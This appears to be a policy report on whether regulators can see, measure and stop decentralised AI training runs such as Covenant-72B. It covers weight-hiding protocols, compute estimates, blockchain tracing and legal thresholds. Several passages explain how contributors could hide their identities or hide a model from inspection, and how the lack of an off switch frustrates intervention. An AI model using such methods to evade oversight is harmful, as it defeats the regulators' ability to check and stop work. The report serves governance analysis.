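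To repeat a miner's work, the validator needs the miner's inputs and starting weights, but other miners do not. A network could therefore share this information only with validators. Macrocosmos instead sent all the data that participants created to a "globally accessible database", because it wanted to trace what everyone was doing. IOTA miners must also follow the prescribed procedure closely enough for the validator to reproduce their work, whereas Gauntlet peers can earn more by improving their training method. The design has not yet supported a large open run, since Orion-100B used only chips that Macrocosmos rented.

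Pluralis wants no contributor to hold the full weights of the model they help train. Long argues that if anyone can copy the finished model, a company with an efficient data centre can run it more cheaply than the network can, and the contributors earn nothing from its use. He proposes that contributors own shares in a model that runs only inside the network. The model's design and data could still be public.

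Splitting the model into stages makes it harder to copy, because each contributor receives only one. But a contributor could leave, rejoin under a new identity and collect the other stages one at a time. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) proposes a way to make stages collected at different times incompatible.

Suppose V is the last matrix (a grid of weights) in one stage and U is the first matrix in the next. At regular intervals, the machines create a new random matrix T that has an inverse, T⁻¹. They replace V with VT and U with T⁻¹U, then delete T. The two changes cancel out, since VT × T⁻¹U = VU, so the model's output stays the same.

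A simplified example uses single numbers in place of the matrix T. In the first change, one stage doubles its output and the next halves its input. In the second change, the first stage multiplies its output by a further 5 and the next divides its input by a further 5. An attacker who copies the first stage after the first change and the next stage after the second gets stages that multiply by 2 and divide by 10, so the signal is a fifth of its proper size. The attacker could easily correct a single number, but in one model the team tested, T was a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix.

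Long and colleagues applied 10,000 of these changes to two models with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, and perplexity changed by less than 0.01 when the calculations were precise enough. When they joined mismatched stages from a 1-billion-parameter model, its perplexity rose above 60,000, about as bad as an untrained model's. Repairing it took at least 60% of the compute needed to train a model from scratch. How well this protects a model therefore depends on who steals it. A thief who could not afford to train a frontier model probably could not afford 60% of the cost either, but a rival developer might find a saving of up to 40% worthwhile.

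An attacker could avoid that expense by observing the same input pass through the network before and after the changes and calculating the correction directly. Long and colleagues consider this impractical and easy to prevent. Their method also assumes that attackers control only a small share of the machines and so can never hold every stage at once. That assumption does not fit an operator like Pluralis, whose own machines appear to have held all the stages of Pluralis-8B. The technique could therefore hide a model from the strangers who train it, but not from the organiser.

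Tests of the technique ran on single machines that simulated a network. Pluralis has used split models, a weaker form of protection, in real open runs. It reports that more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards took part in its first such run, which trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters. Its *What is Agora?* lists a September 2026 run, which the company describes as a systems test, that trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 62.4 billion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, that run used about 1% of Covenant-72B's training compute. Pluralis-8B used about 5%.

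Pluralis-8B probably did not use the changing matrices. Avraham and colleagues trained it with AdamW, a common optimiser that keeps a running average of squared gradients, whereas Long and colleagues developed their training method for optimisers that do not. Contributors to Pluralis's runs still have to receive some weights before they can start. Pluralis's *Running Agora* shows a new machine downloading weights and then waiting in a queue for authorisation.

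The records that coordinate a run can also become more centralised. Pluralis-8B's machines kept a shared directory of participants. Pluralis' *Training Architecture* describes a central service, the Metadata Store, where machines now post their registrations and progress. Participants need to read at least some of these records to work together, but a central service, unlike a public blockchain, can restrict who reads them.

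Long and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the weights would prevent safety evaluations that depend on inspecting them, and could help people run harmful AI services without fear of investigation. They suggest that a diverse group of participants should jointly monitor the model's behaviour and continuously publish measurements. Outsiders could still find out that such a run existed, and could pay to test the finished model through the network. But they could not download and examine a checkpoint, as Covenant AI's competitors can with Covenant-72B.

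## What can an outsider work out from the public record, and what stays hidden?

An outsider can estimate the compute behind Covenant-72B from two published numbers. Lidin and colleagues report that the model has 72.7 billion parameters and that peers trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the total is

6 × 72.7 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

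This is eight times the total for INTELLECT-1 and about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP as 100 times larger than Grok 4, which puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Checking the estimate

Anyone can download the model and count its parameters, but the token count is the organiser's own estimate. Templar Research said during the run that it could not count tokens exactly because peers share only pseudo-gradients. The team therefore estimated the total from the number of active peers and the amount of text the recommended hardware should process in a round, then corrected for failed uploads. When it noticed that peers had sped up, it shortened the rounds, which helped keep the estimate reliable.

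Outsiders can repeat most of this calculation. In each round, a peer on the standard settings trained for 30 steps, with 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens in each step:

30 × 192 × 2,048 ≈ 11.8 million tokens.

An average of 16.9 peers contributed to each update, so a typical round covered about 199 million tokens. Lidin and colleagues give the final checkpoint's step number as 6,190. Each of these steps must be a whole round, because the published total of 1.1 trillion tokens divided by 6,190 is about 178 million, far more than the peers could process in one of a round's 30 short steps. At 199 million tokens per round, 6,190 rounds would cover 1.23 trillion tokens, 12% more than the published total. The correction for failed uploads might explain the difference.

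TAO Daily's *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B* gives a total of 1.2 trillion tokens. This is weak support for the higher figure, because the organisers announced 1.2 trillion as their target at the start and the article may simply have repeated it.

Neither total includes the work behind discarded updates. On average, about 24.4 peers submitted an update each round, and the system left out roughly seven of those updates. If the peers who were left out also processed the standard amount of text, the machines did about 1.4 times as much training as went into the model.

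| What the estimate counts | Tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| The organiser's published total | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Standard workload for the 16.9 peers whose updates counted | 1.23 trillion | 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Standard workload for all 24.4 active peers | 1.78 trillion | 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP |

The lower figures are better for comparing Covenant-72B with other models, since rejected updates did not improve it, while the highest is better for working out how much hardware was in use. A law with a compute threshold would need to specify which figure to use, although all three are hundreds of times smaller than Grok 4's.

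The highest estimate is 1.6 times the lowest, a small spread for this field. In its database of large models, Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it should be accurate within a factor of three, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 30. Epoch AI could not directly estimate the compute for several models that might exceed 10²⁵ FLOP because their developers had disclosed too little. An outsider can therefore estimate the compute used in this open run more precisely than in some of the most important commercial ones.

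However, the settings and participation figures all come from Covenant AI, so the calculation shows only that its numbers are roughly consistent with one another, not that they are true.

Outsiders can use the checkpoints to test roughly whether the peers processed as much text as Covenant AI claimed. Covenant AI's *Covenant72B*, a model page from partway through the run, compares a checkpoint at 420 billion tokens with K2, the conventionally trained model of similar size, at the same point. Covenant-72B scored 47.5% on MMLU, and K2 scored 50.0%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Covenant-72B led by 53.8% to 45.7%. Anyone with enough hardware can rerun these tests. If the peers had processed only a tenth of the claimed text, the model would probably have scored much lower. But better training data can make up for a smaller quantity, so the comparison would not reveal an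 error of 20% or 30%.

### A six-day run that took months

In its December 2025 survey, Epoch AI estimated that Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, had an effective throughput of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. It put a frontier data centre's at about 3 × 10²⁰, roughly 300 times as high. If the Templar estimate is right, the network would need about six days to perform 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

The run took much longer. Templar Research gave the launch date as 12 September 2025, and Epoch AI still described the training as under way in an article on 29 December. Own Your Mind, a small commentary site, dates the first version of the technical paper to 9 March 2026, by which time the model was finished. If Epoch AI's description was current when it appeared, training lasted between 108 and 178 days.

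The round settings imply a similar duration. At about 21 minutes per round, including communication, 6,190 rounds would take 91 days without interruptions. Templar Research described several problems that could have lengthened the run, such as validators running out of memory, which could leave peers with outdated copies of the model. The 20-minute window also may not have applied throughout, since the team adjusted it as peers became faster.

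A total of 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP over 91 days averages 6.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, a fifteenth of Epoch AI's figure. A busy period in December cannot explain the difference, because the network would have averaged only 8.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second even if all 20 places had been full and every peer had done the standard amount of work.

Epoch AI does not explain how it arrived at 9 × 10¹⁷, but the number is very close to the hardware's theoretical maximum. Twenty peers with eight B200 chips each have 160 chips. Epoch AI's earlier article gives a combined 2 × 10²² FLOP per second for 3.7 million chips of the same generation, or about 5.4 × 10¹⁵ each, which comes to 8.6 × 10¹⁷ for 160 chips. The survey probably reported the network's theoretical maximum, although it calls the number effective throughput.

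The survey's forecast also suggests that Templar's real throughput was below 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised networks could grow by 30 to 3,000 times. The lower end appears to come from Folding@home, which peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Dividing that peak by 30 gives 8.1 × 10¹⁶, the same as the figure for a full round of Covenant-72B. At 9 × 10¹⁷, Templar would have needed less than threefold growth to match Folding@home.

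On the standard workload, each of the peers' chips averaged about 5.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second while computing, a tenth of the theoretical maximum. This is consistent with the finding that the chips were computing 94.5% of the time, because that percentage doesn't measure speed. Chips rarely reach their maximum speed in training, and the maximum is about half as high at 16-bit precision as at 8-bit.

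The size of the gap between Templar and a frontier data centre depends on whether achieved throughput or theoretical maximums are compared. Epoch AI's figure of 3 × 10²⁰ assumes that the data centre achieves 30% of its theoretical maximum, so it should be compared with the throughput that Templar achieved, which gives a gap of about 5,000 times. Comparing the theoretical maximums gives a gap of about 1,100 times, which is still well above 300.

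Clark (2026), in *Import AI 439*, quoted the 9 × 10¹⁷ figure and the 300-fold comparison from Epoch AI soon after they appeared. A reader who found the number in both places might have taken it as well established, even though both came from Epoch AI. A better check is to multiply a reported speed by the length of the run and see whether the result fits the model's size.

An inspector who knew about the chips but had no access to the training records would face the same problem. If the inspector saw 160 B200s running for 91 days and assumed that they achieved 30% of their theoretical maximum, the estimate would be 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about four times too high. The published model and token count give a better estimate than observing the hardware would.

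### Is decentralised training still growing 20-fold a year?

Epoch AI estimates that decentralised projects have grown about 20-fold a year, based on a 600,000-fold increase in their scale since 2020. These growth figures do not depend on its estimate of Templar's throughput. If that trend and the slower growth of frontier training both continued, Epoch AI calculated that decentralised projects would catch up in about five and a half years.

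The runs of 2026 give little support for extending that trend. Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs up to then had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and Covenant-72B falls inside that range. From the top of that range, growth of 20-fold a year would have produced a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by October 2026, but none of the known runs with a published token count is within a factor of 10 of that. A regulator should not assume that the growth rate measured up to 2025 still applies, although a few months without a record-sized run do not disprove a long-term trend, particularly after the organiser of the largest permissionless run left its network.

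The growth of these networks depends mostly on how much more hardware they can attract. Epoch AI calculated that a network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. It also valued Bitcoin's mining infrastructure at about $30 billion, enough to pay for an AI site that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Neither figure is a forecast of how large these networks will become.

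### Monitoring a network from its payment records

A public blockchain lets outsiders study a whole network without asking its operators for data. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) analysed almost two years of activity across all 64 of Bittensor's active subnets, which are separate marketplaces for different kinds of AI work. Both work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, so they had a professional interest in the analysis, but they used data that anyone could obtain.

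One study used 6.66 million daily records from Taostats, a service that publishes Bittensor's history. Each record gives the date and a wallet's stake, reward and performance score. The records cover 121,567 wallets between 20 March 2023 and 12 February 2025. Of these, 106,839 acted as miners and 37,642 as validators. Some did both, because a wallet can have different roles in different subnets.

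Bittensor gives more influence to the scores of validators with more stake, and in the public records a few wallets held most of it. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. Rewards were less concentrated, with the top 1% receiving a median of 24%. In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could together have controlled a majority of the stake. Larger and older subnets tended to be less concentrated.

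Lui and Sun also tested what predicted a wallet's earnings, using correlation, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation between stake and reward was about 0.80 to 0.95 for validators and 0.50 to 0.80 for miners. Between miners' performance scores and their rewards, it was only 0.10 to 0.30. Lui and Sun concluded that stake mattered far more than quality.

That conclusion is more convincing for validators than for miners, because a validator's stake directly affects its pay. In the formula in Lui and Sun's appendix, a miner's pay depends on the scores it receives and the stake of the validators who gave them, but not on the miner's own stake. Miners who did well may have kept their earnings staked, in which case rewards produced the stake. The performance score also reflects validators' judgment of a miner, which may not match how useful the work was.

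Lui and Sun proposed capping the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile to make it harder for a small group to take control. In their simulation, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1% or 2% to about 20%. But the data does not show who owns the wallets, and a rich participant could stay below the cap by dividing a large stake among enough of them. The simulation used the existing distribution of stake, so it does not show how people might change that distribution in response to the cap.

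The study shows that two researchers can reconstruct payments, concentration and activity across an entire network. A monitor could use the same approach to notice a new subnet, a sudden increase in participants or one account receiving most of the rewards. Lui and Sun's data ends seven months before Covenant-72B began, so it provides no direct evidence about that run. The same fields also would not reveal how much training the run involved, because a reward is a share of the tokens on offer and has no fixed relationship to FLOP.

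Market prices are an even poorer guide to activity. *Breaking of the Covenant*, in the Bittensor newsletter TAO Times, reported that the total value of Templar's subnet tokens jumped from $20 million to $100 million amid the publicity for Covenant-72B, but the model's training had already finished by then.

Peers kept the run's updates in cloud folders that they controlled and could later empty, so TAO Daily was only partly right to claim that "all updates and rewards" were verifiable on the Bittensor blockchain. An observer who wanted to recheck individual contributions would have had to save the files during the run.

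### Accounts and the people behind them

The organisers of Covenant-72B are easy to identify because the technical paper lists nine authors, including Covenant AI's founder, Samuel Dare. The people who supplied most of the computing power are much harder to identify, and even their number is uncertain.

Lidin and colleagues reported at least 70 participants, a minimum that is reliable only if nobody controlled several accounts at once. If one company ran 10 accounts, the true number could be lower. Templar's payment formula made splitting hardware between accounts less profitable but did not prevent it. Clark described the run as the work of about 20 distinct peers, which is close to the number that could contribute to one update, not a count of everyone who took part.

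Bittensor's white paper, as quoted by Lui and Sun, says that miners "can exist globally and anonymously", though "pseudonymously" would be more accurate. An account appears on the blockchain as a string of characters without a name, but its payments are permanently public. Anyone who later connects the account to a person can attribute all of those payments to that person.

The blockchain contains some clues about common ownership. A Bittensor participant uses one key, the hotkey, for everyday work and another, the coldkey, to hold tokens. The link between them is public, so several hotkeys under one coldkey almost certainly have the same owner. An operator can hide this by using a separate coldkey for each hotkey. An analyst would then have to look for other signs, such as accounts that received their first tokens from the same place, sent their earnings to the same place, or always went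 offline together. These patterns can also arise by chance, or because unrelated people use the same hosting service.

Finding a name usually requires information from outside the blockchain. Suppose a peer earns TAO, moves it to a second account, and then sends it to a cryptocurrency exchange to sell for dollars. An analyst can follow both transfers. If the analyst recognises the final address as the exchange's, the exchange probably knows who the peer is, because most large regulated exchanges check identity documents when a customer opens an account. Exchanges do not publish those records, so an academic or journalist could not get the name this way, but investigators with legal authority could ask for it.

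Investigators have solved serious crimes with this kind of tracing. In 2016, a hacker stole about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex. In February 2022, the US Justice Department announced that it had seized more than 94,000 of them and arrested a married couple in New York. Investigators had followed the bitcoin through many transfers to accounts the couple controlled, then used a search warrant to open an online file containing the keys to the stolen bitcoin. The case shows that moving tokens many times does not necessarily hide their owner. But it took more than five years and required a search warrant, even with billions of dollars at stake. A monitor trying to identify the contributors to a training run within weeks could not count on similar results.

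Tracing a Bittensor miner could be easier or harder than tracing a thief. A thief has good reason to hide, while many miners do lawful work and may sell their tokens under their own names. But a miner who wants to stay hidden can keep the tokens, sell them privately, use an exchange that makes few checks, or pay someone else to open an account. An operator who joined to learn how the network works might not care about the money and could leave the rewards untouched.

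Even a confirmed name identifies only the holder of the exchange account, who might be an employee, a reseller of computing time or a front for somebody else. Blockchain tracing and identity checks therefore work well for investigating an account that has already raised suspicion, but much less well for compiling a complete list of the people behind a run.

Companies that served the peers may hold better evidence than the blockchain does, but it isn't public. Covenant AI required every peer to use Cloudflare storage, so Cloudflare presumably had account details and connection records. Peers who rented their servers also had contracts with a cloud provider. A government might be able to obtain information from these companies.

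### Locations and hardware

Cloud storage also makes it harder to tell where the machines were. An outsider could see that a file had arrived, but not the internet address of the machine that produced it. Even that address might lead only to a rented connection or a relay in another country. Covenant AI described the participants as globally distributed, but Lidin and colleagues do not list the countries or sites involved.

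Lidin and colleagues report that some peers contributed more than the expected eight B200 chips, and Templar Research's recruitment terms also allowed "equivalent" hardware. The validators checked only the updates, so an outsider can't tell from these descriptions what hardware the peers actually used. Own Your Mind made a related criticism, that the project's publicity talked of commodity hardware when participants needed a very expensive server.

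An observer can calculate how much computing power a peer should have needed. Processing 11.8 million tokens with a 72.7-billion-parameter model takes about 5.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so a peer had to sustain about 4.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to finish in 20 minutes. Eight B200s can do this comfortably, but so can a larger number of older chips with fast connections between them. This assumes that the peer did the standard amount of work, which nobody measured directly.

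Establishing who owned the chips is equally hard. A contributor could have bought them, rented them for a week, or borrowed them from an employer with or without permission. If a government had restricted exports of a particular chip, an outsider could not tell from the public record whether a contributor had obtained some illegally.

### Purpose, and work done elsewhere

An outsider can learn a good deal from the published record about the data the organisers used to train Covenant-72B. For most of the run, the model trained on ordinary web text. The final 14.2 billion tokens were a mixture of instructions, computer code, mathematics, synthetic web pages and ordinary text. Peers could also add their own data, so this list can't be treated as complete.

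The public record reveals much less about why people took part. A miner who wants tokens, a researcher who wants an open model and an operator who wants to practise the method before using it privately could all run the same software and submit equally good updates. An unusual update might reveal attempted sabotage, but a useful one doesn't show what its contributor plans to do next. The organiser's stated purpose is public, but its later plans may not be.

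Later plans matter because a small amount of extra training can change a model considerably. The final data mixture made up only about 1.3% of Covenant-72B's training tokens, yet the model's MMLU score rose from 62.5% to 67.1% during that phase. Scores on some easier tests fell slightly. Outsiders could follow this phase because it took place on the public network, but the next phase did not take place there.

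Covenant AI made the chat version offline. Training on its 14.8 billion tokens took about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 1.3% of the compute used in the main run. A single server working at the speed of a standard peer could have finished it in about 17 days. Turning the text predictor into a model that follows instructions therefore didn't require the network that had made the main run so visible.

The public knows about this work because Covenant AI chose to describe it and release the result. Someone else could download the same checkpoint, train it on private data and keep the new version secret. They would not need a Bittensor account or other peers to do this. Neither the original developers nor anyone watching their dashboard would know.

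Companies already develop open-weight models further in private. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and business information, describes improving one in-house over about three months by updating all of its weights instead of adding a small set of new ones. It did not have to publish this account, and an organisation with a harmful purpose could follow the same general procedure without publishing anything.

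Restricting the original download page would do little to stop this. Hugging Face also hosts a copy of Covenant AI's *Covenant-72B-Chat* under a different account, as well as a copy of the base model. Other people may have saved the files on their own machines, where nobody can count them. Testing the released checkpoint is still useful because it shows what every downloader starts with, but it cannot show what a privately altered version can do. A test of the base model may also miss abilities that become usable only after further training.

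Covenant AI's work has also become harder to follow since the company left Bittensor. According to TAO Times, it abandoned three subnets at once when it left. Any training it has done since then on its own or rented machines would not appear in Bittensor's records. When an account stops earning, the blockchain doesn't show whether its owner has switched off the hardware, sold it, or started using it for something else.

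The table scores what an outsider can learn about Covenant-72B and Teutonic-I, the later Bittensor model whose participants trained in private and submitted only finished versions.

| What a monitor wants to know | Covenant-72B | Teutonic-I |
|---|---|---|
| Does the run exist? | **High.** The organisers announced it, and the blockchain recorded accounts and payments. | **High.** The organisers announced it and displayed the contests live. |
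| How large is it? | **Fairly high.** Estimates range from 4.8 to 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, but depend on the organiser's figures. | **Low.** The parameter count is public, but the total training tokens and the work behind losing entries are unknown. |
| Who runs it? | **Mixed.** The organisers are named; most contributors are known only by account, and their locations are unpublished. | **Mixed.** The organiser is known, but an account need not reveal the person or machines behind it. |
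| What does it produce? | **High for released versions, low for private ones.** Anyone can test the checkpoints, but not versions that others keep secret. | **Moderate for the released version, low for private ones.** The weights are public, but the missing tokenizer makes testing difficult. |

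## Does seeing a run allow anyone to regulate or stop it?

A regulator who has found a training run still needs a law that covers it and someone to give orders to. If the run is in a company's data centre, the owner can switch off the machines. The servers behind Covenant-72B had many owners, most of them unidentified, and no owner could have switched off the others' servers. Even so, someone may have been able to stop the training.

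Kryś and colleagues are concerned about fully peer-to-peer networks, which have no centre. The machines coordinate directly, check one another's work with cryptographic proofs, and admit newcomers without a central authority. When a machine drops out, the others reorganise and give its replacement the information it needs. The run would continue even if a court ordered one participant after another to stop.

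The same concern applies to using a finished model. Anyone can download open weights, but serving a large model to many users takes specialised chips, usually in large data centres where a government can intervene. Kryś and colleagues warn that if a peer-to-peer network could also serve such models, there might be "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". They add that people working on decentralised AI recognise the lack of an off switch as a problem but have no clear solution.

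No training protocol was fully decentralised when they wrote in 2025. Covenant-72B, finished the following year, was not either.

### Who could have stopped Covenant-72B

The run depended on several organisations besides the peers, and each had some power to interrupt it.

| Party | What it could have done | How the run might have continued |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant AI, the organiser | Ended the schedule or withdrawn the training data it hosted | Peers could copy the code and find a new organiser |
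| The leading validator | Stopped announcing which updates to combine | Another validator could take over |
| Cloudflare | Closed the storage accounts that peers used to exchange updates | The organiser could move to another storage company |
| Bittensor's governing group | Changed the blockchain's software to stop payments | Peers could work unpaid or move to another blockchain |
| Code and model hosts | Removed the program and checkpoints | Peers already had copies |
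| Token exchanges | Stopped trading TAO | Peers could sell privately or keep their tokens |
| Compute suppliers | Cancelled contracts with peers who rented servers | New peers could replace them |

Covenant AI had the most control. It adjusted the training schedule during the run and could presumably have ended the run the same way. Peers who wanted to continue would then have needed someone else to score their work, host the data and arrange payment.

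Training also depended on the validator, because all the peers had to combine the same updates. Lidin and colleagues describe a single validator that chose the updates and broadcast its choice to the network. If it had stopped, training would probably have stalled within a round or two and resumed only when another validator replaced it.

Cloudflare could have stopped the exchange of updates just as quickly. The storage locations were public, so the company could easily have found the right accounts. But many companies sell similar storage, so an order to Cloudflare alone would probably have delayed the run by only days or weeks.

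Acting against the peers would have been much harder. Covenant AI tried to keep slightly more of them active than the run needed, so that another could quickly replace any that dropped out. Having spare peers protects a run against a legal order to one peer as well as against a broken server. To stop the training this way, a government would have had to act against most of the peers or their suppliers at about the same time, and their locations were not public.

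Acting through exchanges would have been slower. A peer that could not sell its tokens could have kept training until it ran out of money, though not for long with a server bill of $36,000 a month.

All these parties are private, so a government would need legal authority over them, or help from a country that has it. It would also have to act before the run ended. Covenant-72B took at least three months to train, which might be long enough for a domestic court order but not for a request that must pass through several countries.

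### Who holds the keys to Bittensor

The blockchain's governing group is easier to identify than the peers. According to the *Governance* page of Bittensor's documentation, protocol changes and other privileged operations go through an administrative power called sudo. Three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, which created Bittensor, jointly control sudo, and the project calls the keyholders the Triumvirate. Token holders have no vote on the blockchain.

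Bittensor's token holders used to have a limited check on the Triumvirate. A December 2024 edition of Bittensor's *Governance* describes a Senate of the leading validators that other holders had backed with their tokens. A majority of the Senate had to approve the Triumvirate's proposals. The developers have since removed the Senate's voting function from the software, so the Triumvirate formally faced fewer checks in mid-2026 than it had 18 months earlier.

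Three keys can change Bittensor's code, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in the Opentensor Foundation's *The Bittensor Delegates Charter* that openness and decentralisation are "immutably written into its code". Bittensor's roadmap more candidly describes an "operationally centralized project" whose founders kept control to protect it and intend to hand that control over in stages.

Bittensor's *Governance Plan* proposes a replacement for the current system. A group of up to 20 selected members would submit proposals, and two of the three Triumvirate members would have to approve each one within seven days. Up to 32 large token holders and subnet owners would then have 24 to 48 hours to object, and the proposal would take effect automatically unless 51% of them voted against it. The project had not deployed this system by mid-2026, and even once it does, the second stage will have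 no effect until the project fills the seats.

The present arrangement is convenient for a regulator because three key holders could carry out an order to stop paying a particular subnet. Under the planned system, the order would also have to pass a vote by people who might be in many countries and have money at stake.

### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, about a month after the Covenant-72B paper appeared, Covenant AI's founder, Samuel Dare, accused Bittensor of misleading people about who controlled it. In a statement that The Block quoted, he called the promise that no single entity would control the network "a lie". He described the arrangement as "decentralization theatre", claiming that Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, effectively controlled the Triumvirate and made changes whenever he liked.

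Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant AI's subnets, taken away the team's power to moderate its community channels, and deprecated its subnet infrastructure. He also accused Steeves of timing large token sales to pressure the company.

Steeves's first public replies did not address these allegations. He wrote that the episode would lead to the first subnets that "run headless and as true commodities", and announced a new form of ownership that would depend on how long a team committed to locking up its tokens. BTC-ECHO, a German cryptocurrency news site, noted at the time that nobody had independently confirmed Dare's account.

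Other people in the network defended Steeves. TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit* quoted one who credited him with making their project possible and called Dare's portrayal "completely misguided". A co-founder of Bitcast, another Bittensor project, argued that a subnet is an open network of contributors, so decentralised training would continue without Dare. TAO Daily treated it as significant that these owners took sides, since they had commercial reasons to stay neutral, but they also had commercial reasons to support the co-founder of the network that pays them.

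Bittensor's own documents support part of Dare's case by showing that the holders of three keys could change the network without a vote, despite its publicity about decentralisation. The documents do not show that Steeves controlled the other key holders or that he did what Dare alleged. An analyst could use the blockchain to check when payments to the subnets stopped and which accounts sold tokens, but could not learn the reasons from those records.

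If Dare was right about the payments, the dispute shows how someone could put pressure on a run without touching its computers. Covenant-72B had already finished training, so the dispute didn't test whether such pressure would stop a run.

Removing an organiser may not end the work for long. Teutonic replaced Covenant AI's project within days, though with a much smaller model. In *OAPN #3*, OpenAgents claimed that some people connected to Templar had moved to its network. OpenAgents was promoting that network, but the claim is plausible because the skills and published methods are useful elsewhere.

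The promised reform also relied on the central keys. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported that token holders would be able to take over a subnet more than a year old once they had built up enough "conviction", with the trigger set at 10%. They could start building conviction immediately, but no takeover could happen until someone used sudo again.

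### Which rules cover a run this size?

A regulator able to stop a run still needs legal grounds to do so. Several laws and proposals use training compute thresholds to determine which models they cover. Covenant-72B's published token count implies about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, which is above some of these thresholds and far below others.

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Covenant-72B compared with the threshold | Result |
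|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines: general-purpose model | 10²³ | 4.8 times as large | Probably covered |
| EU AI Act: presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | About a 21st | Below the threshold |
| California: frontier model | 10²⁶ | About a 208th | Not covered |
| 2025 draft treaty: monitored training | 10²² | 48 times as large | Would need approval |
| 2025 draft treaty: prohibited training | 10²⁴ | About half | Below the ban |

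Counting the work behind rejected updates raises the estimate to 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, but this does not move the model across any of the thresholds.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, is the furthest from applying. Its most demanding duties also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A permissionless network with no company behind it might never reach that revenue, however large its models became.

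The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that probably covers Covenant-72B. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. This test is indicative, so a model that meets it can still fall outside the definition if it can do only a narrow task. Covenant-72B answers questions on many subjects, so it probably doesn't qualify for that exception. The act's duties also apply to developers outside the EU who make a model available there.

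The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer must then notify the Commission, assess the risks and reduce them. The Commission can also put a model trained with less compute in this category if its capabilities or impact are comparable. It would have little reason to do so for a model that performs about as well as one from 2023.

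Teutonic-I is harder to classify because its total number of training tokens is unknown. A model of its size reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 1.9 trillion tokens. Regulators can see that it exists but cannot tell whether it meets the Commission's test.

### Who is the provider?

The AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", meaning the person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Under the Commission's guidelines, when several parties develop a model together, the provider is usually the coordinator but can be the collaboration itself, depending on the case.

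Covenant AI fits the description of a coordinator. It designed the model, chose the main training data, ran the project and released the weights under its own name. The peers sold computing work and had no say in the release, so they are unlikely to count as providers. Hugging Face would not become a provider merely by hosting the files.

The guidelines would be harder to apply to a network in which no one had these roles. The Commission could call the collaboration the provider, but it would still need a person or organization to contact. Covenant AI's departure from Bittensor raises a milder version of this problem. The company remained responsible for the model it had released, but a different team now ran the subnet, so a regulator who wrote to the subnet's current owner would not have reached the company.

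Covenant-72B's Apache licence probably reduces Covenant AI's duties under the EU AI Act. The act exempts providers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, if they publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. They still need a copyright compliance policy and a public summary of the training content. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk.

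Open participation makes the training summary difficult to complete because peers could add their own data. An organiser could describe the data it supplied and explain that others may have added more, but it is uncertain whether the Commission would accept such a summary.

The exemption also excludes models that their developers monetise. Covenant AI charges nothing for the weights, but the subnet's token rose in value amid the publicity for the finished model. The Commission's discussion of monetisation deals mainly with payments and other conditions for using a model. It is unclear how the Commission would treat a project whose backers can profit from a token while the model is free to use.

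Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model usually becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Covenant-72B, that threshold is 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 25 times what Covenant AI used to make the chat version. Someone could therefore change the model's behaviour considerably without taking on any of a provider's duties.

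The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That power might lead Covenant AI to take down its own download page, but the company could not retrieve copies that other people had saved. The duties for a model of this size mainly require documents about the finished model, and they are not designed to stop training in progress.

### What a treaty with inspectors would change

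Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose much stronger controls in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt progress towards AI that far surpasses humans. No government has adopted their draft treaty, and they acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. The draft is still a useful test because it would regulate training directly and has an article on decentralised methods.

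Under the draft, developers would need approval for any training run above 10²² FLOP, and countries would ban runs above 10²⁴. Covenant-72B falls between these thresholds, so it would need approval but would not be banned for its size. A run using a little over twice as much compute would be banned. INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B, at about 6 × 10²² and 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, also fall between the thresholds.

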